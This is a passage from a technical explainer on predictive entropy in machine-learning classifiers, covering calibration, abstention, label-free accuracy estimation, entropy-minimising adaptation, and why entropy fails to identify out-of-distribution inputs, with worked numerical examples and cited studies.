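They tested the link on two tabular datasets, on credit defaults and bank marketing. They trained six kinds of classifier, then trained separate models to predict each classifier's squared error from the inputs and the classifier's forecast. The loss predictors had a larger advantage over self-entropy when the classifier was worse calibrated on its worst subgroup. The advantage was negligible, even within subgroups, for logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were all well calibrated. A hospital might still do better than entropy if it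 has information that the model lacks, such as a doctor's notes.

All of this concerns calibration on the inputs being evaluated. The sensor model from the previous section is calibrated only at its training noise. At four times that noise, its mean entropy is 0.07, far below its NLL of 3.20.

### Entropy and the largest probability

People often use the largest predicted probability in place of entropy, but the two can disagree about which forecast is more uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) explains the difference by deriving an uncertainty measure from each loss. When labels are drawn from the model's own forecast $q$, entropy is the expected NLL, one minus the largest probability is the expected error rate, and $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$ is the expected Brier score.

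| Forecast | One minus the largest probability | Entropy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.950 | 0.56 |

The prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is more useful for choosing a single label, because the best guess is right 60% of the time, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more useful for narrowing down the possibilities, because it rules out a label. With only two labels, all three measures always rank cases in the same order, since they all rise as the larger probability falls towards one half.

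### Abstaining on uncertain cases

The most direct use of predictive entropy is to decide when a model should not answer. The operator computes the entropy of each prediction and passes the most uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. Researchers evaluate this procedure on a labelled test set by plotting the average loss on the remaining cases against the share rejected. A smaller area under this loss-rejection curve is better.

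Hofman and colleagues prove that rejecting cases in order of their expected loss minimises the expected area, so the right measure of uncertainty depends on the loss the user cares about. Suppose a calibrated model gives half of its cases the forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the other half (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and may abstain on half of all cases. Rejecting the cases with the highest entropy leaves an NLL of 0.693 and an error rate of 50%, while rejecting those with the lowest maximum probability leaves an NLL of 0.950 and an error rate of 40%.

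In an experiment with a random forest on CoverType, a dataset with several classes, matching the uncertainty measure to the loss worked best, in line with the theory. The difference was clearest for the error rate. On CIFAR-10 the choice of measure may hardly matter, because the uncertainty about any one image usually involves only a few classes.

The amount of calibration needed for abstention depends on the rejection rule. An operator who always rejects the most uncertain tenth of cases only needs the cases ranked correctly by uncertainty. With two labels, changing the temperature doesn't change this ranking, so even a badly overconfident model can abstain well. With more labels, overconfidence can change the ranking. For example, doubling the logits turns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) and lowers its entropy from 0.950 to 0.600. The forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0) stays the same, with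 an entropy of 0.693, so it goes from the less uncertain of the two to the more uncertain.

A fixed threshold also requires correct probabilities. If a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of 0.2, the clinic should refer every patient whose largest forecast probability is below 0.8 or, equivalently, whose entropy exceeds 0.500 nats. The clinic's overconfident model gives every patient a largest probability of 0.9, so the clinic refers nobody and its average loss is 0.3 per patient, compared with 0.2 if it had referred everyone.

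Abstention fails on errors that a model makes with high confidence. Qendro, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, trained a five-layer network to recognise six activities, such as cycling and climbing stairs, from the motion sensors of nine people. The network gave high probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and did the same when the input was random. No entropy threshold could have removed most of those errors without also rejecting many correct answers.

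That network was small and is now old. More recently, Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) classified galaxy images into nine shapes with 97% accuracy and reported that misclassified or underconfident predictions had higher entropy. This result is encouraging but easier to obtain than it sounds, because underconfident predictions have high entropy almost by definition and the dataset left out many ambiguous galaxies, where abstention would be most useful. For four of the nine shapes, it included only galaxies on which at least 93% of volunteers had agreed.

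### Estimating accuracy without labels

The same reasoning can apply to a whole dataset. If a model's confidence is calibrated, its average confidence on a batch of unlabelled inputs equals its accuracy on them. A hospital could then estimate a classifier's accuracy on the hospital's own scans before paying to have them labelled.

Entropy estimates NLL, so it has to be converted to estimate accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) rescales it to $1 - H(q)/\ln K$, which is 1 for a certain forecast and 0 for a uniform one. This score still has to be matched to accuracy on labelled validation data, because it isn't the probability of being right. For example, the forecast (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) scores 0.135, although a calibrated forecast of this kind is right 60% of the time.

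Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates accuracy on unlabeled data with a single threshold. If a model is right on 90% of its validation images, ATC sets the threshold so that 90% of those images score above it. If only 78% of a new hospital's images score above that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The scores need not be calibrated, but the share of cases below the threshold must still match the error rate after the shift.

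Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues compared ATC with two alternatives. One is temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen so that average confidence equals validation accuracy. The other, difference of confidences, subtracts the validation gap between confidence and accuracy from every new confidence. They tested the methods on 197 shifted datasets, which comprised corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and seven collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions. In the CIFAR training data, the commonest class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The table gives the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, averaged over the three classification tasks:

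| Method | One setting for all classes | A separate setting for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Separate settings helped because the networks were overconfident when they predicted common classes and underconfident when they predicted rare ones. These errors partly cancel in the validation average but stop cancelling when the mix of classes changes. On test data that contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, the error was 27.0 points with shared settings and still 21.7 with separate ones. Combining several scores, including entropy, gave the most reliable estimates overall.

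Confidence-based methods also have trouble with models that give the same confident answer to everything. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) points out that a model can be consistently confident while predicting only a few of its classes, and recommends the nuclear norm, which also reflects how widely the predictions spread over the classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of a matrix with one row of probabilities per input. Suppose a two-class model is certain about all four of its inputs. The nuclear norm is 2 if the model assigns them all to one class and 2.83 if it assigns two to each, but entropy is zero in both cases. The paper reports that the nuclear norm outperformed methods based only on confidence under distribution shift. It would presumably be misleading on a dataset where nearly all the inputs belong to one class.

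No estimate of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose someone reverses the wires of the sensor from the previous section, so that every reading changes sign. Because the classes are symmetric and equally common, the distribution of readings does not change. Entropy stays at 0.06 and every other statistic of the unlabelled forecasts also stays the same, but accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3% and NLL rises from 0.06 to 8.06. Estimating accuracy without labels always requires an assumption about how the relation between inputs and labels could have changed.

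### Adapting a model by lowering its entropy

Engineers can also change the model to reduce its entropy on new data. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. Tent takes a trained network and recomputes the statistics of these layers from a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It then adjusts only the layers' scale and shift parameters, using gradient descent to lower the average predictive entropy. Wang and colleagues found that this reduced errors on corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet.

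The gradient shows what the method does to a single forecast. A small step that lowers the entropy as fast as possible changes each logit in proportion to

$$q_k\,\big(\ln q_k + H(q)\big).$$

For the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), these values are 0.31, −0.16 and −0.15, so the step makes "dry" more likely. The formula doesn't contain the label, so the step is the same whether the forecast was wrong or already perfect. Any benefit must come from adjusting shared parameters over many inputs, so that confident and mostly correct forecasts influence the uncertain ones.

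Adapting a model by lowering its predictive entropy can help or fail, as the sensor example shows. The original model's class boundary is at a reading of zero. Suppose a fault adds a constant to every reading, and an engineer moves the boundary in small steps that lower the average entropy. Entropy is high only for readings near the boundary, so the boundary moves towards where readings are sparser.

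| Constant added | Accuracy before | Entropy before | Accuracy after | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.10 | 97.7% | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 57.9% | 0.10 | 50.0% | 0 |

When the fault adds 0.5, the readings cluster around 1.5 and −0.5. The boundary lies between the clusters and settles halfway, which repairs the model completely. When the fault adds 1.5, the clusters are at 2.5 and 0.5, both above the boundary. The boundary then keeps moving down, and the model ends up assigning every reading to the same class. The average entropy before adaptation does not predict this collapse, and the collapsed model ends up with lower entropy than the repaired one.

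Collapse can happen even when the sensor works. If only positive cases arrive for a while, the boundary moves away from them and later misclassifies negative ones. Adapting the scale of the logits creates a different problem. Multiplying the logits by ever larger numbers drives the entropy to zero without changing any prediction. Accuracy stays the same, but NLL grows without limit if some predictions are wrong.

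A common remedy is to reward variety across the batch by subtracting the entropy of the average forecast from the average entropy. The collapsed model then scores 0 and the repaired one scores $0.06 - 0.693 = -0.63$, where lower is better. This works if the batch contains a mixture of classes. Entropy minimisation in general assumes that the model's most probable labels are mostly right on the new inputs and that the classes form separate clusters. It also makes entropy less useful as a warning, since the adaptation lowers it directly whether or not the forecasts improve.

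### Average entropy as a reported metric

Researchers can't compute a model's NLL on inputs from classes it wasn't trained on, so some report its average predictive entropy on those inputs and treat a higher value as better. Ferianc, Maji and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a study of networks that store numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured average entropy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

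Average entropy isn't a scoring rule, because it doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes. A model that has learned nothing and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 for every image has an average entropy of 2.303 nats, the highest possible value. Its accuracy on equally common digits is 10%.

When Ferianc and colleagues stored the network's intermediate values with three bits or fewer, the version that used Monte Carlo dropout collapsed and its entropy rose. The paper describes the result as "complete and rightful uncertainty" on the clothing images or the test set. That description is defensible for the clothing images, but high entropy on the test digits is a sign that the classifier is broken. Their main conclusion, that 8-bit weights and similarly reduced intermediate values cause no significant loss of quality, is better supported because they also report error rates and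 calibration.

Raising the temperature increases average entropy without changing any predicted class, so researchers can easily improve this metric on any network. Training methods can have a similar effect. Prakash and colleagues multiply the distances between an image and each class by a constant during training, then drop the constant at prediction time. If the constant is greater than 1, this flattens every forecast, including those for familiar galaxies. They judged the method by how well it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and flattening every forecast doesn't guarantee that separation.

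High entropy is arguably desirable on inputs from new classes. A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct answer for an airplane, and an even split at least avoids a confident mistake. But the even split is a useful warning only if the classifier is more certain about cats and dogs. A paper that reports average entropy on unfamiliar data therefore also needs to report entropy on familiar data, preferably as a full distribution, and a measure of separation such as AUROC or FPR@95.

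In the sandstorm example from the first section, the weather classifier's average entropy is 0.60 nats on foreign evenings and 0.20 on ordinary ones, and its AUROC is 0.89. A uniform forecaster has an average entropy of 1.099 on both and an AUROC of 0.5. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), a later study of low-precision Bayesian networks, uses this kind of comparison. It reports accuracy on ordinary digits, AUROC for separating ordinary from ambiguous digits, and AUROC for separating both from clothing. A network that collapsed to uniform forecasts would do badly on all three.

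Separation isn't enough by itself either, because a model can separate the two kinds of input and still give poor probabilities for the familiar ones. Accuracy and NLL on familiar data cover that. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, report all of these together for several small classifiers that share one frozen image network. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used predictive entropy to separate its images from corrupted versions:

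| Classifier | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 hidden units | 97.1% | 0.098 | 0.9% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Dense, 128 hidden units | 97.1% | 0.118 | 1.2% | 0.71 | 56% |
| Spectral circulant | 97.1% | 0.136 | 1.7% | 0.68 | 60% |
| Spatial circulant | 96.5% | 0.433 | 2.6% | 0.64 | 63% |

The classifier with 128 hidden units separates the images slightly better, but the one with 32 has the better NLL, so neither measure can replace the other. A higher AUROC is not clearly an advantage, because a classifier that handles mild blur well should remain confident on mildly blurred images, which lowers its AUROC. Corrupted images still have correct labels, so NLL on them would test the probabilities more directly.

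## Why high entropy does not identify out-of-distribution inputs

The argument for using predictive entropy to detect OOD inputs assumes that a model is uncertain about inputs unlike its training data, that this uncertainty raises entropy by spreading the forecast over several labels, and that familiar inputs get confident forecasts with low entropy. If these assumptions were all true, an engineer could set a threshold using familiar inputs alone and treat any input with higher entropy as OOD.

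Benchmarks partly support the argument. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), the entropy of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94, and from CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 0.89. When the network was trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 instead, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.81. These results are all much better than guessing, but each premise of the argument has exceptions, some of which would remain even if the classifier were perfect.

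### Familiar inputs with uncertain labels

Some familiar inputs are hard to label, and a good model should give them high entropy. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, argue that predictive entropy is unsuitable for OOD detection because using it means mistaking these inputs for unfamiliar ones. They add that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because their curated datasets contain few ambiguous examples. They built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST to demonstrate the problem.

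*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* describes how the ambiguous images were made. The researchers used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and can turn codes back into images. They mixed the codes of two different handwritten digits and decoded the result into an image partway between the two. They then drew several labels for each image from the probabilities predicted by an existing ensemble of digit classifiers, so that an image halfway between two digits would carry both labels. They also used the ensemble to filter out images that looked like junk. This produced 60,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 test images, which they combined with equal numbers of ordinary MNIST digits.

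In *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network called LeNet and a modified ResNet-18 on Dirty-MNIST, which contains both ordinary and ambiguous digits. They then tested both networks on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. For both networks, the entropies of the clothing images overlapped heavily with those of the ambiguous digits, so no entropy threshold could separate clothing from digits. The ResNet's entropies did correctly distinguish ambiguous digits from ordinary ones, so the network had learned its task, and further training on the same data would not have removed the overlap.

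Half of Dirty-MNIST is ambiguous by design, but most real datasets presumably have a smaller share of ambiguous inputs. A simple calculation shows how much this share matters. Suppose that every clear familiar input has lower entropy than every unfamiliar input, and that ambiguous familiar inputs have the same entropy distribution as unfamiliar ones.

| Share of familiar inputs that are ambiguous | AUROC | FPR@95 |
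|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.975 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 90% |

When 5% of familiar inputs are ambiguous, the detector can reject all the ambiguous ones and still accept 95% of familiar inputs. When 10% are ambiguous, it has to accept half of them to reach 95%, and it then accepts half of the unfamiliar inputs too. The AUROC barely changes between these two rows, so reporting only AUROC can hide the problem.

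Ambiguity also occurs naturally, since many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-label images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They tested five networks, from a ResNet-18 to a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. The multi-label images had much higher average uncertainty than other ImageNet images, and scores based on the networks' outputs separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

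This result covers a subset that was bound to be difficult. The AUROC for a mixture of familiar inputs is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so detection on ImageNet as a whole is better. The result is still useful because it shows which familiar images cause false alarms. Collecting more photographs of cluttered desks would not make them less ambiguous.

### Confidence far from the training data

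A model can also be confident about inputs unlike anything it has seen. For many networks, this follows from the way they compute their logits. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. While the same units stay active, a network built from ReLUs computes each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

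The matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ change only when some unit switches on or off. A finite number of units has finitely many on–off patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. An input that moves away from the data in a straight line must therefore enter some region and never leave it. In that region, every logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between any two logits eventually grows with distance unless their rates are equal.

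A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show this. Suppose its training data lie between 0 and 1, and its logit gap between two classes is

$$g(x) = 4\max(0, x) - 3\max(0, x-1).$$

The gap rises by 4 per unit of $x$ between 0 and 1, and by 1 per unit for all $x$ above 1.

| Input | Logit gap | Larger probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |
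| 27 | 30 | almost exactly 1 | $3 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| −7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The input at 7 is far outside the training range, but its entropy is about 700 times lower than that of the input in the middle of the range. Temperature scaling can't prevent this because it divides the logit gap by a constant, so the same low entropy occurs farther out.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that multiplying an input by an ever larger number almost always leads a ReLU network to a high-confidence prediction. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, study inputs in which only one feature grows, such as a patient's record with a single extreme laboratory value. They prove that the predicted probabilities eventually stop responding to further changes in that feature. If the feature also affects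 every logit at a different rate, the probability of one class approaches 1. They extend the first of these two results to ensembles and to several other measures of uncertainty.

These theorems have conditions. Ulmer and Cinà assume that $V$ has no zero entries in the outermost region, and the last row of the table shows a case where this assumption fails. Below zero, neither ReLU is active, so the gap stays at 0 and the network is maximally uncertain.

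*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that arbitrarily high confidence is unattainable when inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) questions whether multiplying an input by a large factor is a good way to model an unfamiliar one. A handwritten digit with all its pixel values multiplied by ten is arguably still a digit. The theorems therefore seem most relevant to tabular data, where entering a value in the wrong units can make it a thousand times too large.

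Researchers have proposed remedies for this failure. For bounded inputs such as images, Hein and colleagues added a training step that finds the most confident prediction around points away from the data and lowers it. They report that this reduced confidence far from the data without harming the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that its probability dominates those of the original classes far from the training data. Neither remedy helps with familiar but ambiguous inputs, and an unfamiliar photograph may not be far enough from the training data for these theorems to apply.

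### The label and the origin of an input

A network can be very confident on an out-of-distribution input without making a mistake. For the sensor from earlier sections, the correct logit gap for a reading $x$ is $8x$. If the sensor jams and reads 10, the logit gap is 80 and the entropy is about $10^{-33}$ nats. That reading is 18 standard deviations from the nearer class, so something has clearly gone wrong. But the forecast is exactly right if the reading came from one of the two classes, because a reading of 10 is $e^{80}$ times more likely under the first class than under the second.

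Bayes' rule shows what the forecast leaves out. If class $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$ and produces the input $x$ with density $p(x \mid k)$, then

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)}.$$

Dividing every density by a trillion changes nothing, because the factor cancels. An ideal classifier therefore gives the same forecast for a typical input and for one that is a trillion times rarer under every class, as long as the ratios between the classes are the same. The odds that an input is OOD are

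$$\frac{\pi_{\text{out}}\, p(x \mid \text{out})}{\pi_{\text{in}}\, p(x \mid \text{in})}.$$

The denominator contains the overall density of familiar inputs, which cancelled in the previous formula. The numerator depends on what unfamiliar inputs look like and how often they occur, and familiar training data contain no information about either. (Density models try to supply the missing denominator, with difficulties of their own.)

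In the sensor example, an entropy threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary readings rejects only those between about −0.21 and 0.21. It accepts a reading of 10 and would accept a reading of a million. Even with an ideal classifier, the threshold rejects some ordinary readings while accepting extreme ones that a broken sensor might produce.

Li and colleagues' central claim is that high entropy does not identify out-of-distribution inputs, because a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels to assign, while detection requires knowing whether the input came from a different distribution. In one of their examples, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks was given pictures of dogs. It confidently classified many of them as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs had the same distribution as on real trucks. Its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes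 dogs from trucks. Another example used ImageNet networks to detect the "striped" images in Textures, a dataset of surface patterns. Every output-based score performed about as well as chance.

When an in-distribution input and an out-of-distribution input receive the same forecast, no function of the forecast can separate them. In that sense, it is right to call the resulting errors irreducible. But how often this happens with real data is an empirical question. Entropy doesn't measure whether an input is out-of-distribution, though high entropy can still be evidence that it is.

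### How often unfamiliar inputs pass

Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on images from outside the known classes. An ordinary single network gave many of these images entropies near zero, and the shape of the entropy histogram varied with the method. Averaging the predictions of the networks in an ensemble moved the histogram towards higher entropy. This alone is weak evidence of better detection, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is never lower than the average of the members' entropies, whether the input is familiar or not.

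Li and colleagues ran a larger-scale test on 14 image networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD, Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) as the unfamiliar data. They compared four scores computed from the logits: entropy, the largest probability, the largest logit, and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. With the largest probability as the score, a detector set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over all networks and datasets. This false positive rate (FPR@95) also averaged more than 60% for each of the other three scores.

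An uninformative score would let through 95% of out-of-distribution inputs, so these detectors do better than chance, but few users would accept them as a safeguard. Newer and larger networks helped somewhat. With the largest-probability score, a ResNet-50 let through 77% of ImageNet-OOD, 66% of Textures and 70% of iNaturalist, while ConvNeXt V2-L, a much stronger classifier, let through 70%, 55% and 63%.

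The paper also tests BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96.3% of the time on familiar text. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR@95 was between 0.950 and 0.957 for all four scores, which is no better than guessing. On QNLI, a dataset of questions and passages from Wikipedia, the paper's text gives a figure above 0.92, but its table gives values between 0.83 and 0.88.

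The SNLI result is weaker evidence against the detector than it seems. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so a model that has learned the task well should label many of the caption pairs correctly and confidently. If it does, the detector has failed to flag a change of source that did little harm. QNLI is a better test of confidence on inputs for which the model has no correct label, because its task is to decide whether a passage answers a question. The scores were only slightly informative on QNLI.

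### Why softmax confidence often works

Pearce and colleagues start from the opposite puzzle. If softmax confidence had nothing to do with unfamiliarity, it should score an AUROC of 0.5 on detection benchmarks, but it typically scores between 0.75 and 0.99. Methods designed specifically to capture uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. They look for an explanation in the last layer of the network, where each logit is the product of three quantities:

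$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

Here $h$ is the vector of features the network extracts from the input, $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. Training tends to give the classes weight vectors of similar length that point in evenly spaced directions. It also groups the training examples of each class around their own direction.

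An unfamiliar input usually lacks the patterns that the network has learned to respond to, so its features tend to be weak, and $\lVert h \rVert$ is small. This has the same effect as a high temperature. Where some of the patterns are present, they tend to occur in unusual combinations, so $h$ doesn't point towards any one class. With some simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues reduce the largest probability to

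$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert h \rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \max_k \cos\theta_k\right)\right]}.$$

For ten classes, the formula gives:

| Feature strength $\lVert h \rVert$ | Largest cosine | Largest probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.702 | 1.26 |

The entropies are for the case where the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. Weak features alone or an odd combination alone would raise the entropy only modestly, but together they raise it a lot.

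Two experiments support the account. The first used small networks trained on three classes of digits, with the final-layer weights frozen in various arrangements, and clothing images as the unfamiliar data. Every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only the evenly spaced and the freely trained weights gave high AUROCs. The second used a network trained on tiny black-and-white digits and tested on about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all had features reminiscent of digits. A network with a single numerical input has no comparable features to extract, so the paper considers low-dimensional pictures of runaway confidence misleading.

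They also estimated why detection fails. They trained ResNet-18s on each of five datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data, and compared entropy with a density estimate fitted to the final features. Where the density estimate did better, they attributed the difference to the softmax, either because it gives confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs or because its entropy is also high for ambiguous familiar ones. They attributed the remaining failures to familiar and unfamiliar inputs having the same features.

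| Training data | AUROC of entropy | Lost to the softmax | Lost to overlapping features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |

On average, overlapping features reduced performance by 7.4 points and the softmax reduced it by 4.2, but the softmax was the main problem on the two simplest datasets and overlap was the main problem on the other three. This attribution relies on a good density estimate, because any error in the estimate counts as overlap.

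Overlap is the harder of the two problems to fix with a better formula. Every score based on the logits is a function of the final features, so if a dog and a truck produce the same features, no such score can tell them apart. Li and colleagues tested for overlap by training a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images, although a real detector would not have both to train on. Even with the largest network, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

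Pretraining reduces the overlap. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, entropy reached an average AUROC of 99.5%. But that test used five very different datasets of satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Pretraining may also make the "unfamiliar" inputs familiar. In a comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues saw a jump in detection for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Those models had already trained on the collection that supplied the images counted as unfamiliar.

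Pearce and colleagues, who defend softmax confidence, studied familiar data with little ambiguity and used unrelated datasets as outliers. They warn that softmax confidence may be less effective in other settings, so their findings are compatible with those from Dirty-MNIST. Entropy works best for detecting out-of-distribution inputs when familiar inputs are easy to label and unfamiliar ones look very different.

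### Other scores from the same forecast

Entropy usually detects out-of-distribution inputs slightly better than the largest probability does. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the average AUROC was 88.4% for entropy and 87.7% for the largest probability. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) tested both on new classes at 11 levels of severity and found that entropy did better for the median network at 8 of them. Both scores remain competitive with much more elaborate ones. Li and colleagues reject the whole approach, but still write that simple methods such as the largest probability tend to give state-of-the-art results, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

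The GEN score, short for generalized entropy, is a more deliberate attempt to improve on Shannon's formula. Liu, Lochman and Zach proposed it in 2023. It adds up

$$\sum_k q_k^{\gamma}\,(1-q_k)^{\gamma}$$

over the most probable classes, with a small exponent such as $\gamma = 0.1$. Raising a tiny probability to the power 0.1 makes it much larger, so GEN responds strongly to small amounts of probability spread over many classes.

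Suppose one ten-class forecast splits almost evenly between two classes and gives each of the others one in a million. Another gives 0.9 to one class and 0.011 to each of the other nine. The first is more suspicious by entropy (0.693 nats against 0.545), but the second is more suspicious by GEN (6.52 against 3.75). GEN's ranking would help detect unfamiliar images if classifiers tend to split probability between two classes on ambiguous familiar images but spread small amounts across all classes on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues reported a higher average AUROC for GEN than for earlier scores of this kind across six ImageNet classifiers, so the pattern seems to hold at least for those classifiers.

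GEN can't recover information that the forecast doesn't contain. With two classes, it ranks inputs in the same order as entropy, so it would accept the jammed sensor too. It would also fail on the dogs that the car-and-truck network confidently classified as trucks.

### Training on outliers

Another approach is to train the classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, engineers collect a set of outliers and add a second term to the training loss:

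$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\ln q_y(x)] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\!\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln q_k(x)\right]$$

The first term is the usual NLL on familiar data. The second is the NLL on outliers if their labels were drawn at random, and it is lowest for a uniform forecast. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

At any given input, the forecast that minimises the total is a weighted average of the true label probabilities and a uniform distribution. The weights are the density of familiar inputs there and $\alpha$ times the density of outliers. The method therefore makes entropy reflect an input's origin. If there are ten classes, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a clear picture of a cat is as common among the outliers as in the familiar data, the best forecast gives "cat" a probability of only 0.70, and the entropy is 1.27 nats. Where neither kind of training data occurs,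 the loss doesn't constrain the forecast.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and small ImageNet-style photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most of the new-class datasets but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the outlier photographs.

Accuracy fell on inputs that the network should have been able to classify. It fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% under covariate shift, measured on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections. The loss function doesn't make this inevitable, because mixing a uniform distribution into a prediction leaves the most likely class unchanged. But the network has to generalise from the outliers it is trained on, and it seems to have learned to be less confident on some unusual pictures of cats and trucks as well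 as on pictures of other things. The experiment covers one architecture and one set of outliers, so the drop in accuracy may be larger or smaller in other settings.

Adding a "none of the above" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did much worse on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works when engineers can anticipate what inputs will appear. That may be possible for a factory camera that records only parts, hands and tools, but Li and colleagues doubt that it is for a self-driving car.

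### Unfamiliar inputs or likely errors

Whether these failures matter depends on what the detector is for. Many users don't care where an input came from. They want to know whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 images:

| Type of image | Number | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 45 |
| Known class, shifted appearance | 80 | 20 |
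| New class | 20 | 20 |

A perfect OOD detector would flag the 100 images in the last two rows. It would catch 40 of the 85 errors but miss the other 45, which are all on familiar images, and it would reject 60 correct answers.

A user who wants to catch errors benefits from high entropy on ambiguous digits, because many of the answers will be wrong, and from low entropy on a cartoon cat that the model recognises. Li and colleagues make a similar point about covariate shift, noting that engineers design networks and training data to keep predictions the same when an object moves within the picture or the lighting changes. Using those predictions to detect such changes works against the design. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the aim is to generalise to shifted inputs or to detect them.

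Some users do need to know the origin. A biologist looking for undescribed species wants photographs that belong to no known class, not confusing pictures of common beetles. An engineer monitoring the jammed sensor wants to know about the fault even if the classifier's answers are still right. For these purposes, an entropy threshold is at best an easily computed first filter. A range check on the sensor's readings would have caught the fault immediately.

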